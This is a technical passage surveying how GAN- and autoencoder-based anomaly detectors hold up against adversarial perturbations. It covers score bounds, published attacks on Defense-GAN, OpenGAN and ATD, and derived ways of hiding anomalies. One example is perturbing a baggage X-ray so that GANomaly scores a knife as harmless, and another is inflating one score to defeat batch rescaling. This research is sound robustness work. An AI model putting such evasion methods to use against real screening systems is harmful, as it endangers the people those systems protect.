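The simplest way to avoid the search is to train an encoder for a finished GAN. The code released with *f-AnoGAN* (Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues, 2019) first trains a Wasserstein GAN, a variant that usually trains more steadily, and then uses the finished generator and discriminator to train an encoder E. The score still combines an image residual with a difference in discriminator features, but uses G(E(x)) instead of G(ẑ).

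Other detectors train the encoder together with the GAN. They build on the bidirectional GAN (BiGAN), whose discriminator examines pairs. It receives either a real image with its computed code, (x, E(x)), or a generated image with the code that produced it, (G(z), z). E and G can only make these pairs indistinguishable by becoming inverses of each other. *Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection* (2018) introduced a detector of this kind, now known as EGBAD, with the score

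A(x) = α · L_G(x) + (1 − α) · L_D(x).

Here L_G is a reconstruction loss. L_D measures either how far the discriminator's output for (x, E(x)) is from the label "real", or how much the discriminator's features differ between the pairs (x, E(x)) and (G(E(x)), E(x)).

E and G are exact inverses only if training reaches its theoretical optimum, which often doesn't happen. G(E(x)) may then differ from x even when x is normal, which is a serious problem for a detector that relies on reconstruction. Zenati, Romain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection*, therefore added two more discriminators. One, D_xx, learns to distinguish the pair (x, x) from (x, G(E(x))), which pushes the reproduction towards the input. The other does the same for codes. Their detector, ALAD, uses the features f_xx of the layer just before D_xx's output:

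A(x) = ‖f_xx(x, x) − f_xx(x, G(E(x)))‖₁.

ALAD, the detector by Zenati and colleagues, does not score anomalies by pixel distance, because two images that look alike can be far apart pixel by pixel. It also does not use the output of its discriminator D_xx, which would do no better than chance if the model were perfectly trained. ALAD ran several hundred times faster than AnoGAN.

GANomaly, described by Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon, in *GANomaly*, chains three networks. An encoder G_E turns the input into a code z, a decoder G_D turns z into a reproduction x̂, and another encoder E turns x̂ into a code ẑ. GAN training makes the reproductions realistic, and two further losses keep x̂ close to x and ẑ close to z. The score is the distance between the two codes:

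A(x) = ‖G_E(x) − E(G_D(G_E(x)))‖₁.

Akcay and colleagues reason that the code z may capture an anomaly that the decoder, trained only on normal images, cannot reproduce. The anomaly is then missing from both the reproduced image and its code ẑ, so the two codes differ. One intended use is screening baggage X-rays for knives, guns and gun parts.

| Detector | Where the code comes from | What the score compares |
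|---|---|---|
| AnoGAN | A search of 500 gradient steps | Pixels and discriminator features |
| f-AnoGAN | An encoder trained after the GAN | Pixels and discriminator features |
| EGBAD | An encoder trained with the GAN | Input and reproduction, plus a discriminator term |
| ALAD | An encoder trained with the GAN | Features of the discriminator D_xx |
| GANomaly | The encoder of an autoencoder | Two latent codes |

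These detectors' performance on clean data depends partly on implementation details. When Di Mattia and colleagues reimplemented EGBAD, the version that corrected known errors in the original code performed worse than the version that followed that code.

### How far a perturbation can move the score

Suppose a detector could search perfectly and used only the Euclidean distance between an image and its reproduction. Its score would be the exact distance to the generator's range, the set of all images that G can produce:

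d(x) = min over z of ‖x − G(z)‖.

This is the error of the perfect autoencoder described earlier, so a perturbation δ can change it by at most its own length. If G(z*) is the image in the range nearest to x, then

d(x + δ) ≤ ‖x + δ − G(z*)‖ ≤ ‖x − G(z*)‖ + ‖δ‖ = d(x) + ‖δ‖.

The same holds in reverse when the perturbation is removed, so

|d(x + δ) − d(x)| ≤ ‖δ‖.

The derivation requires no assumptions about the generator G, so the bound holds even if G is badly trained or small changes in the latent code cause large changes in G's output.

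A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values. If the attacker may change each by 8/255, the longest possible perturbation has a Euclidean norm of

√3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74.

A two-sided attack can raise a normal image's score and lower an anomaly's by at most 1.74 each, so it cannot reverse their order if the anomaly's score starts more than 3.48 higher. A one-sided attack cannot reverse a gap of more than 1.74.

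With an encoder, the reproduction also moves, and the amount depends on the Lipschitz constants of the networks. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the encoder has the constant L_E and the generator L_G, a perturbation δ can move the reproduction by up to L_G · L_E · ‖δ‖. The reconstruction error ‖x − G(E(x))‖ can therefore change by up to

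(1 + L_G · L_E) · ‖δ‖.

If both constants were 5, the bound for the colour image would be 26 × 1.74 ≈ 45. The largest possible distance between two such images, one all black and the other all white, is about 55, so the bound would rule out almost nothing. But the bound is only an upper limit, and a real attack may achieve far less.

ALAD controls part of this factor with spectral normalization, which fixes the most that a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. It applies this constraint to the encoder as well as the discriminators. Zenati and colleagues added it to stabilise training and found that it also helped in the encoder. The constraint doesn't cover the generator, so it doesn't bound the whole score.

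The choice between search and encoder matters less when an attack hides an anomaly than when it causes a false alarm. An encoder's reproduction G(E(x)) is in the generator's range, so its Euclidean distance from x is at least d(x). After an attack δ, the error is therefore at least d(x) − ‖δ‖. If an anomaly has an exact distance of 6 and an encoder-based error of 9, an attack of norm 1.74 might lower the error by more than 1.74, but never below 4.26, so a threshold of 4 would still catch the anomaly. The error of a normal image has no matching upper limit. Even if the image's exact distance is 0.5, its error could rise far above the threshold if the encoder maps the attacked image to a poor code. This agrees with the one-sided tests by Lo and colleagues, in which normal digits were much easier to attack than anomalies.

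This lower limit applies only when the score is a distance between images. GANomaly compares codes and ALAD compares features, and either can match while the images differ. An expressive decoder can also make the limit useless, because it can produce images close to the anomalies. This may have happened for many of the anomalies in the seven-detector comparison, where the code probably held more numbers than the image had pixels.

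### Why the guarantee is weaker in practice

AnoGAN's search takes 500 steps from a random start and may not find the nearest image in the generator's range. Normal images may then have large errors even without an attack, and the threshold must be above those errors. An attacker might also perturb a normal image so that the search finds a poor match, which could raise the score by more than the bound for the exact distance allows. But an imperfect search, like an encoder, cannot reduce an anomaly's image residual below its exact minimum.

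AnoGAN's feature term weakens the guarantee in both directions. Even if the search minimised the complete two-part loss perfectly, the triangle inequality would only limit the change in the score to

(1 − λ) · ‖δ‖₁ + λ · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The first term is under control, but the second depends on how strongly the discriminator's features react to δ. Strong reactions of this kind are what make ordinary image classifiers easy to fool. Setting λ to 0.1 reduces the effect tenfold but doesn't cap it.

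Some anomalies are too close to normal images for the guarantee to cover. Suppose a defect covers a patch of 4 by 4 pixels in a colour image, and each of its 48 values differs from the nearest normal image by 0.5, half the brightness range. The distance is √48 × 0.5 ≈ 3.46, just under the 3.48 that the guarantee requires. But the guarantee is a worst case, and this defect would be hard to hide in practice. If the generator's reproduction stayed the same, the attacker could reduce the distance only by changing those 48 values, which would lower it from 3.46 to about 3.25. Raising the scores of normal images would be easier, because every pixel can contribute.

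The guarantee doesn't help if the generator can reproduce the anomaly. This problem occurred in the AnoGAN experiments, where the autoencoder adapted to diseased patches. A more expressive generator reproduces normal images better but may also reproduce more anomalies, so improving the generator doesn't necessarily widen the gap between the two.

### Attacks on a search inside a classifier

A latent search also hinders PGD, which would have to follow the gradient through a loop of hundreds of steps. The best evidence on how to attack such a loop comes from experiments on Defense-GAN, a defence for classifiers that uses the same kind of search. These experiments provide a method of attack, but they didn't test it against the anomaly scores of AnoGAN, f-AnoGAN or GANomaly. The later discussion of network traffic covers black-box attacks on AnoGAN and ALAD.

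*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) purifies an image x before classifying it. The defence searches for the code ẑ that brings G(ẑ) closest to x, then gives G(ẑ) to the classifier instead of x. The search takes L gradient steps from each of R random starting points and keeps the best result. This is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation, which the generator should be unable to reproduce. According to the paper, the choice of L and R is critical and may be hard to make without knowing the attack. A longer search can reproduce the perturbation too.

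Samangouei and colleagues tried a white-box attack that unrolled the search, treating each step as a layer of one very deep network and computing the gradient through all of them. On MNIST, it caused misclassification in at most 30% of cases for the weakest model and in under 5% for the strongest, even with no limit on the perturbation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, took this as a sign that the attack was broken, because an attacker with no limit can replace the image entirely and should always succeed. They concluded that the gradient had become unusable as it passed through the unrolled search.

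They avoided the problem by searching the latent space themselves. Starting from the code nearest to the clean image x, their attack minimises

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is low when the classifier gives the wrong answer and c balances the two aims. The result is an image that the generator can produce, that looks like x and that the classifier gets wrong. The gradient passes through G only once. The attack succeeded on every image in under a minute each, with perturbations about 1.46 times as large as an undefended classifier required. A perfect projection onto the range would leave such an image unchanged and pass the error on to the classifier.

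The real Defense-GAN survived this attack because its imperfect search moved the images to slightly different codes. Athalye and colleagues then used a technique they had developed, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). At each step of the attack, BPDA does the following:

1. It runs the full search on the current attacked image and gives the result, G(ẑ), to the classifier.
2. It computes the gradient of the classifier's loss at G(ẑ).
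3. It applies this gradient directly to the attacked image, as if the search had returned its input unchanged.

BPDA's shortcut is reasonable because the purified image is supposed to resemble the input. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors tend to average out over many steps. Against Defense-GAN, BPDA lowered accuracy to 55%. Nicholas Carlini later posed breaking Defense-GAN completely as an open challenge.

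Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, met the challenge in a revision of work that first appeared in 2017. They combined the latent search with expectation over transformation (EOT), a method for attacking systems that behave randomly. Instead of fooling one random outcome, EOT maximises the average loss over many. Defense-GAN's search starts from random codes, so the image it reproduces varies from run to run. The attack therefore looks for a code z that maximises

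average over τ of ℓ*(G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖),

while keeping G(z) within the budget around the clean image. Here τ is random noise, σ sets its size, and ℓ* is high when the classifier is wrong. Averaging over 100 noise samples at each step favours images that remain misclassified when the search lands nearby. With this attack, Jalal and colleagues lowered the accuracy to 3% on the MNIST test set.

| Attack on Defense-GAN | Search used by the defence | Result |
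|---|---|---|
| Unrolled gradient | Real | Under 5% to 30% misclassified, depending on the model |
| Latent search | Assumed to be perfect | 100% success |
| BPDA | Real, 20,000 steps | 45% success, 55% accuracy left |
| Latent search with EOT | Real, 20,000 steps | 3% accuracy left |
| Latent search with EOT | Real, 200 steps | 5% accuracy left |

Samangouei and colleagues recommended the 200-step search. Its results vary more from run to run, so Jalal and colleagues also had to try several noise sizes for each image.

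The last three attacks were allowed large perturbations, with a Euclidean norm of up to about 4.0 on a 28 by 28 image. This is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 36 of the 255 brightness steps. Athalye and colleagues reported successful perturbations of this size, and Jalal and colleagues adopted it as their limit.

### From the classifier to an anomaly score

Some steps of these attacks can be shown mathematically to carry over to AnoGAN, but others need changing, most clearly BPDA. BPDA's usual shortcut assumes that any change in the input changes the reproduction by the same amount. If a pixel is 0.80 in the input and 0.50 in the reproduction, the error is 0.30. Under this assumption, darkening the input pixel by 0.01 also darkens the reproduction by 0.01, so the error stays at 0.30. The predicted gradient is therefore zero for every pixel, and an attack on the image residual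 cannot start.

The attacker should instead hold the reproduction fixed for one step. Darkening the pixel to 0.79 then lowers the error to 0.29, and a new search updates the reproduction before the next step. If the search has found a minimum, this gradient is exact, because a slight change in the code there has no first-order effect on the loss. This also holds for AnoGAN's feature term, since AnoGAN uses the same loss for the search and the score. If the search converges poorly, the gradient is only approximate, but the attacker still doesn't need to unroll the search's 500 steps.

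An attacker can also use the latent search to hide an anomaly from an exact distance score, by finding the nearest image G(z*) and moving the anomaly straight towards it. Under a Euclidean budget, this lowers the score by the full length of the perturbation, so the bound derived above cannot be improved. If d(x) is smaller than the budget, the attacker can submit G(z*) itself, which has a distance of zero.

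EOT is as relevant to AnoGAN as to Defense-GAN, because both start their search from a random code. An attacker would average gradients over several starts to find a perturbation that works on most runs. An evaluation with a single start could overstate the attack by counting a run that succeeded by chance, or understate it by following a noisy gradient.

Attacks fooled Defense-GAN on 97% of images, but we can infer little from that about how often an attacker could hide an anomaly from AnoGAN. A classifier can confuse two digits that the generator draws equally well, so an attacker can cross the boundary between them without leaving the generator's range. To hide an anomaly that lies outside the range, an attacker has to move it closer, and the experiments on Defense-GAN did not measure how hard that would be.

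Jalal and colleagues built a simple defence, Invert and Classify, in order to break it, and this is the part of their work closest to an anomaly detector. The defence rejects any image whose distance from its reproduction is at least a threshold η, which is the same test a reconstruction-based detector uses. A perfect search would reproduce an attack image from the generator's range exactly, so the distance would be zero and the image should pass. They report that their attack lowers the defence's accuracy to 0%, but also that none of the attack images fooled the complete system on photographs of faces, which they attribute to the imperfect search. Even a complete success would show only that the classifier fails on images in the generator's range, which a distance test is designed to accept.

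### Redirecting an encoder

Replacing the search with an encoder removes these complications, because the detector then computes its score in one pass and ordinary PGD can follow the gradient through it. In *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) showed that an attacker can redirect the output of such a model. Their main target was a VAE-GAN, a VAE whose decoder also trains against a discriminator. In their scenario, a sender compresses an image into a code and a receiver decodes it. The attacker slightly changes the image so that the receiver sees something else.

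Kos and colleagues compared three attack objectives. The classifier attack trains a classifier on the latent codes and perturbs the image until this classifier assigns it to the target class. The reconstruction attack uses the VAE's loss to make the image's reproduction match that of a target image. The latent attack minimises the distance between the code of the perturbed image and a target code, such as the average code of all zeros. All three attacks penalise large perturbations but set no fixed limit on their size.

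| Attack | Average change per value, MNIST | Average change per value, house numbers | Time for 1,000 MNIST images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.120 | 0.032 | 277 s |
| Reconstruction | 0.131 | 0.043 | 734 s |
| Latent | 0.105 | 0.051 | 236 s |

The averages are root mean squares on a scale from 0 to 1. For MNIST, the latent attack's 0.105 is slightly larger than the 25/255 (0.098) that Lo and colleagues later allowed per pixel. The house numbers come from SVHN, a collection of small colour photographs. The reconstruction attack was slow because it had to generate a full reconstruction at every step.

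On MNIST, the latent attack made the model reproduce at least 96% of the images of each other digit as zeros, and the reconstruction attack did so for at least 98%. The classifier attack succeeded on 29% to 90% of images, depending on the original digit. When the target was a 4, it always fooled the classifier attached to the codes, but the decoder produced no image that counted as a 4. Kos and colleagues also found that random noise of similar size to that of a simpler attack left the reproductions largely unchanged.

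Success depended heavily on the digits. With average codes as targets, the latent attack turned ones into any other digit at least 96% of the time, but turned zeros into ones only 11% of the time. A separate classifier judged success after the reproduction had passed through the model again, so the classifier's mistakes affect these rates. On the house numbers, about 85 of 100 reproductions from the latent attack were convincing zeros, compared with about 5 of 100 from the reconstruction attack. Kos and colleagues found no effective setting for the classifier attack. Some of the perturbed house numbers already looked like zeros to a person, which weakens the claim that the model alone caused the errors.

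The study measured the model's output images, not anomaly scores, but the effects on the two main types of score can be worked out from their formulas. If a detector uses pixel error and a normal 1 is reconstructed as a 0, the error rises and may cause a false alarm. The same attack doesn't hide an anomaly, because a normal-looking reconstruction still differs from the anomalous input. To hide the anomaly, the attacker has to make the reconstruction match it more closely.

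For GANomaly, the situation is reversed. Its score depends on the input only through the first code, z = G_E(x):

A(x) = ‖z − E(G_D(z))‖₁.

If an attacker perturbs an X-ray of a bag with a knife until its first code equals that of a harmless bag, the decoder draws the harmless bag and the second encoder produces the same code as it would for that bag. The two bags therefore get identical scores. The knife remains visible in the input, but the input isn't used after the first encoding. The latent attack of Kos and colleagues therefore provides a direct way to hide anomalies from GANomaly. Their experiments don't show how small a perturbation would suffice, because their VAE-GAN was trained on all ten digits, while GANomaly's encoder is trained only on normal images and may respond differently to a knife.

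Another potential weakness of GANomaly's published procedure is that it rescales a test set's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If an operator did the same with each batch of incoming images and used a fixed threshold, an attacker could hide anomalies by adding one image with an extremely high score. If a batch's scores range from 1 to 5, an anomaly that scores 5 is rescaled to 1.0. If the attacker adds an image that scores 101, the anomaly's rescaled score falls to 0.04. This problem wouldn't affect the AUROC, because rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores.

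### Sensitivity of the decoder

An attack on the input passes through both the encoder and the decoder, so its success doesn't show which of them is more sensitive. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (Lu and Chen, 2023) tested the decoder alone, using PGD to find small changes to the codes that damaged the reproduction. The tests covered three kinds of VAE on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. On MNIST, where each code had 10 numbers, moving a code by a Euclidean distance of 1.0 was enough to make one VAE reproduce digits as almost entirely black images.

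Lu and Chen also compared VAEs with deterministic versions that have the same layout but output a single code instead of a distribution. The deterministic versions were slightly more robust. Robustness here is the area between a curve of image quality under attack and a fixed limit. On MNIST, it was 0.049 for the deterministic models and 0.043 for the VAEs. On CelebA, with 128 numbers per code, it was about 0.037 for both. Lu and Chen suggest that the difference shrinks as the codes grow longer, although the datasets also differed.

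Another experiment varied the weight that a VAE's training gave to encoding separate properties of an image in separate parts of the code. Increasing this weight from 1 to 50 lowered the robustness measure from 0.0209 to 0.0179. Adversarial training on perturbed codes helped against perturbations about as large as those used in training, but it made the model worse against much larger ones by one measure of image quality.

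In the bound for encoder-based detectors, these experiments concern L_G, the amount by which the decoder magnifies a change in the code. They don't measure L_E, which determines how far an attacker can move the code by changing the image. An attacker usually controls only the image, so a fragile decoder is dangerous only if the encoder passes the perturbation on to the code. VAEs may have an advantage at that stage. Lu and Chen cite earlier work in which VAEs resisted perturbed inputs better than classic autoencoders, although their own experiments found the opposite ranking for perturbed codes.

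## Detectors that use a GAN's discriminator

The simplest way to detect anomalies with a GAN is to train it on normal data, discard the generator and score each input by A(x) = 1 − D(x). Scoring takes one pass through the discriminator, with no latent search or reconstruction. ALOCC applies its discriminator's score to restored images, whereas AnoGAN uses only the discriminator's internal features. GAN training teaches the discriminator to distinguish normal data from whatever the generator currently produces, which is a different task from recognising anomalies and becomes impossible if the generator matches the normal data perfectly.

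### What an ideal discriminator computes

Let p_data(x) be the density of normal data at a point x and p_g(x) the density of the generator's samples. At that point, the quantity that the discriminator maximises is

p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_g(x) · log(1 − D(x)).

The maximum is where the derivative with respect to D(x) is zero, which means p_data(x)/D(x) = p_g(x)/(1 − D(x)). Solving for D(x) gives the ideal discriminator:

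D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

Suppose a common normal image has a data density of 0.8 and a rare one has 0.01. Early in training, the generator's densities for them might be 0.2 and 0.04. The ideal discriminator then returns 0.8/1.0 = 0.8 for the common image and 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 for the rare one. Once the generator matches the data, it returns 0.8/1.6 = 0.5 and 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. Every input that the data or the generator can produce gets the same score, so the score carries no information.

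Most anomalies are in regions where the data density and the generator density are both practically zero. If both are exactly zero, the formula gives 0/0, and neither term of the training objective depends on D(x), so the output there depends only on how the trained network extrapolates. If the data density is 10⁻⁹ and the generator density is 10⁻¹², the ideal discriminator returns 0.999, so an almost impossible input scores as more normal than the common image above.

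Ordinary GAN training doesn't constrain the discriminator's response to inputs that neither the dataset nor the generator produces. A normal image with a PGD perturbation is usually such an input, which helps an attacker. The discriminator's score also lacks the bound that applies to an exact distance to the generator's range, which a perturbation can change by at most its own size.

### How OpenGAN chooses a discriminator

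In practice, GAN training rarely reaches the point where D(x) = 1/2 everywhere, and some discriminators from earlier stages detect anomalies well. *OpenGAN* (Kong and Ramanan, 2021) selects such a discriminator for open-set recognition, in which a classifier trained on certain classes must also reject inputs from any other class. Kong and Ramanan saved the discriminator at regular points in training, tested each saved version on a validation set that included real outliers, and kept the best. The basic version, OpenGAN-0, uses outliers only to choose the discriminator, not to train it.

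Choosing which version of the discriminator to use requires real outliers, because the generator's samples are a poor substitute. Kong and Ramanan found no correlation between how well a discriminator separated real from generated data and how well it detected unfamiliar classes. Choosing the last version, or the one with the lowest training error, also failed.

OpenGAN also trained GANs on features instead of pixels. The features are the 512 numbers that the second-to-last layer of an ordinary classifier produces for each image. When some of a dataset's classes were treated as normal and the rest as anomalies, OpenGAN-0 reached an AUROC of 0.973 with features and 0.971 with pixels on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, which has more varied photographs, it reached 0.907 with features and 0.795 with pixels. These figures may be optimistic, because they come from the validation set that was also used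 to choose the discriminator.

A stricter test used TinyImageNet as normal data and outliers from one dataset to choose the discriminator, which was then tested on other datasets. When the outliers came from CIFAR-10, the pixel version scored only 0.550 on handwritten digits, while the feature version scored 0.997. A plain classifier trained directly on CIFAR-10 outliers, without a generator, scored 0.101 on the digits with pixels and 0.916 with features. Generated data thus helped the detector generalise, but much of the gain came from the classifier's features.

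The full OpenGAN also trains on real outliers. Its discriminator learns to give high outputs to normal data and low outputs to real outliers and generated samples. None of these experiments included an attack.

### Attacking the detector instead of the classifier

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, attacked OpenGAN and a range of other out-of-distribution detectors. In out-of-distribution detection, the normal data are usually one labelled dataset and the anomalies usually come from other datasets. The normal data in this paper were CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of similar small photographs. The results are averages over eight sets of anomalies, from handwritten digits to flowers.

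Most of the detectors obtain their anomaly score from a classifier. A common choice is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely class. A low maximum suggests an unfamiliar input. Earlier studies had tested some of these detectors by attacking the classifier's decision, which made the detectors look robust. For example, a classifier might give a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.90 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog". A successful attack on the decision might swap the two values. The classification would then be wrong, but the maximum would still be 0.90, so the anomaly score wouldn't change. An attack on the detector would instead spread the probabilities evenly over the classes.

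Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared attacks on classification and detection in OSAD, a defence that combines adversarial training with denoising layers and an autoencoder. Attacking its classification of normal images cut accuracy to 0.419 but lowered the detection AUROC only from 0.827 to 0.813. Attacking the detection score cut the AUROC to 0.544 but left accuracy at 0.777. Lo and colleagues had found the same with autoencoders.

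Weak attack settings had also hidden the problem. The ALOE paper, which trains a classifier on attacked normal images and attacked real outliers, used a budget of 1/255 on CIFAR-10. The ATOM paper attacked only outliers. Attacks with a budget of 8/255 lowered ATOM's AUROC from 0.983 to 0.447 when they targeted only anomalies, and to 0.156 when they targeted only normal images.

The next table gives the AUROC of several detectors with CIFAR-10 as normal data, under a PGD attack through the whole detector with perturbations of up to 8/255. HAT (helper-based adversarial training) is a defence for classifiers, and the vision transformer is a large pre-trained image network without any defence. For the classifier-based detectors, the table shows results for one of the study's four scoring rules.

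| Detector | Clean | Normal attacked | Anomalies attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGAN, pixels | 0.818 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| OpenGAN, features | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 |
| Vision transformer | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| OSAD | 0.827 | 0.544 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| ALOE | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| HAT | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
| ATD, the study's own method | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

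Every earlier detector did worse than guessing under the two-sided attack. Under one-sided attacks, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider more realistic, the three adversarially trained detectors stayed above 0.5. The undefended vision transformer, which has no generative part, failed as completely as the pixel version of OpenGAN.

OpenGAN's figures are somewhat uncertain. Its designers run the network in training mode during testing, so an image's score depends partly on the other images in its batch. Azizmalayeri and colleagues followed this procedure for OpenGAN but corrected it for their own detector. They also used only 10 attack steps on the earlier methods, compared with 100 on their own. They found that 10 steps were enough for HAT and OSAD, but didn't report checking this for OpenGAN.

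### The Adversarially Trained Discriminator

Their own method, the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD), keeps OpenGAN's basic design but replaces the ordinary classifier that supplies the features. ATD uses a classifier trained with HAT and removes its last layer, which leaves a feature extractor f that reacts less to small perturbations. The generator G then learns to produce features, not images, because features have fewer dimensions and are easier to imitate. The networks compete over the objective

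E[log min D(f(x*))] + α · E[log(1 − max D(f(x*)))] + (1 − α) · E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

The first average is over normal images, the second over real outliers and the third over random codes z. Each x* is an attacked version of an image x within the budget. D is trained to increase the total and G to decrease it, with α = 0.5. One round of training works as follows:

1. PGD changes each normal image to lower the discriminator's output, as in an attempt to cause a false alarm.
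2. PGD changes each real outlier to raise the output, as in an attempt to hide an anomaly. The outliers are photographs of food.
3. The generator turns random codes into features, which enter the discriminator without any attack.
4. The discriminator learns to give the attacked normal images a high output and the other two groups a low one, while the generator learns to raise the output for its own features.

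A separate set of real outliers, photographs of house numbers, then decides which saved discriminator to keep, as in OpenGAN.

On CIFAR-10, ATD's AUROC under the two-sided attack with a budget of 8/255 was 0.693, far above HAT's 0.415. With CIFAR-100 as normal data, ATD's AUROC was 0.877 on clean images and 0.553 under the same attack. Halving the budget to 4/255 raised its AUROC under attack to 0.883 on CIFAR-10 and 0.742 on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, lowered the CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 only from 0.693 to 0.688, so the gradient seems usable for attacks.

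The scores behind the averages vary widely with the type of anomaly. With both groups attacked, ATD still scored 0.937 on flowers and 0.902 on handwritten digits, but only 0.470 on TinyImageNet. It scored 0.380 on CIFAR-100, which isn't part of the average. TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100 are the most similar to the normal data, CIFAR-10, so ATD is still worse than guessing under this attack when the anomalies resemble normal data.

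The ablations, in which Azizmalayeri and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time, suggest where the robustness comes from.

| Version of ATD | Clean | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.943 | 0.693 |
| Extractor with standard training | 0.706 | 0.029 |
| Discriminator with standard training | 0.947 | 0.511 |
| No extractor, generator makes images | 0.923 | 0.560 |
| No extractor, generated images also attacked | 0.916 | 0.546 |

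The robust extractor matters most. With it, even a discriminator without adversarial training reached an AUROC of 0.511 under attack, higher than any earlier detector in the comparison. With an ordinary extractor, the AUROC fell almost to zero, because a small change in the image can move its features a long way before they reach the discriminator. No version left out the generator, so the ablations don't show how much GAN training contributed.

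### Are generated samples already adversarial?

Azizmalayeri and colleagues give two reasons for not attacking the generated data. The generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator misclassifies, so they regard these samples as natural adversarial examples that need no further perturbation. They also expect that attacking the generated samples, which keep changing, would make training unstable.

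They illustrate the design with a two-dimensional example. Rectangles of normal points lie in a plane with a region of outliers to one side. Other points, spread randomly over the plane and redrawn in every round, stand in for generated data. A small network learns to separate the normal points from the rest, with an attack budget of 1:

- When training attacks the normal points, the network leaves a wide margin around them, except on the side where the outliers are.
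- When training attacks the outliers, the boundary on that side moves closer to the normal points. This protects slightly against hidden anomalies but makes false alarms easier to cause.
- When training attacks only the random points, the network gains no robustness to hidden anomalies.
- When training attacks both normal points and outliers, as ATD does, the result combines the first two effects.

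This example has no generator, so it can't test whether generated samples are already adversarial. The random points were not trained to fool any model, yet attacking them still didn't help, so the lack of benefit must have another cause. One possibility is the constant redrawing of the points, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest as the explanation.

The ablation is closer to a real test, but it does not settle the question. Attacking the generated data lowered the two-sided AUROC from 0.560 to 0.546, a small difference reported without error bars. The ablation also used the version that generates images, not the final version, which generates features. The result supports the choice not to attack the generated data, but not the proposed reason for it. A direct test would run PGD on the generated samples and measure how much the discriminator's output rises, which would be very little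 if the samples were already fully adversarial.

Another difficulty is that a generated sample is a useful adversarial example only if it is an anomaly that receives a normal score. The discriminator easily recognises the anomalies from a poor generator, so they are not adversarial. A perfect generator produces features that receive normal scores, but these are normal features, and training the discriminator to reject them would bring back the output of 1/2. The generator therefore has to stay somewhere between these extremes, and nothing in the objective keeps it there. This may be why ATD needs real outliers both for training and for choosing the discriminator.

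### Later comparisons

ATD's strong published results depended partly on extra data. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, point out that its feature extractor had learned from additional images, which another classifier had selected from a huge collection and labelled. They retrained ATD without these images and attacked it with 40 PGD steps at 8/255. Their own detector, HALO, is a classifier with no generator. It is trained on attacked normal images and attacked real outliers, and it scores an input by how evenly it spreads its probabilities across classes. TRADES is a standard form of adversarial training for classifiers. The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as normal data and both normal and anomalous images attacked.

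| Anomalies | ATD, extra data | ATD | TRADES | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.447 | 0.350 | 0.445 | 0.489 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.523 | 0.406 | 0.492 | 0.574 |
| House numbers | 0.542 | 0.376 | 0.518 | 0.619 |
| Textures | 0.559 | 0.460 | 0.481 | 0.706 |
| Places | 0.517 | 0.388 | 0.492 | 0.550 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.959 | 0.955 | 0.336 | 0.771 |

Without the extra images, ATD did worse under attack than both guessing and TRADES on all five datasets other than the digits. On clean data, it still beat TRADES on every dataset. The version with extra images also used a different network and trained for longer, so the images may not explain the whole gain. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that unstable GAN training overfitted the detector to the simple digits. HALO did better on the other five datasets, so a generator isn't necessary for this degree of robustness. But no method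 exceeded 0.5 under the two-sided attack when CIFAR-100 was the normal data.

They also tested HALO and a version of ATD with extra data on perturbations made for each other. With CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, a two-sided attack made for HALO lowered ATD's AUROC from 0.843 to 0.680, while an attack made for ATD itself lowered it to 0.438. HALO's AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.692 under the attack made for ATD, and to 0.455 under its own. In both cases, the transferred perturbations caused about 40% of the drop in AUROC that a direct attack caused, although one detector's score comes from a GAN's discriminator and the other's from a classifier. The detectors share a robustly trained CIFAR-10 classifier, which could explain the transfer. The test had no random-noise control, so it doesn't establish how much of the drop was specific to the attack.

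*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the ATD paper, found another weakness in the method. It first confirmed the published robustness with a much longer attack of 1,000 steps and ten random starts, which left ATD at 0.691 on CIFAR-10. It then split each dataset's classes into normal and anomalous groups. With this split, ATD scored 0.490 on CIFAR-10 without an attack and 0.324 under a two-sided attack. ATD had learned from its outliers to recognise images from a different dataset, which helps little when normal images and anomalies share the same style.

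Mirzaei and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose normal data are centred on 0 and the training outliers on a point 10 units away. The best boundary between them is halfway, at 5, so anomalies centred at 4 in the same direction mostly pass as normal even before an attack. Training outliers centred at 4 would put the boundary at 2. RODEO therefore uses a diffusion model to turn normal images into similar but anomalous ones and trains a classifier on attacked versions of both. On the split CIFAR-10 classes, its AUROC was 0.796 on clean data and 0.627 under attack. In the ordinary test with anomalies from other datasets, its AUROC under attack was 0.695, almost the same as ATD's.

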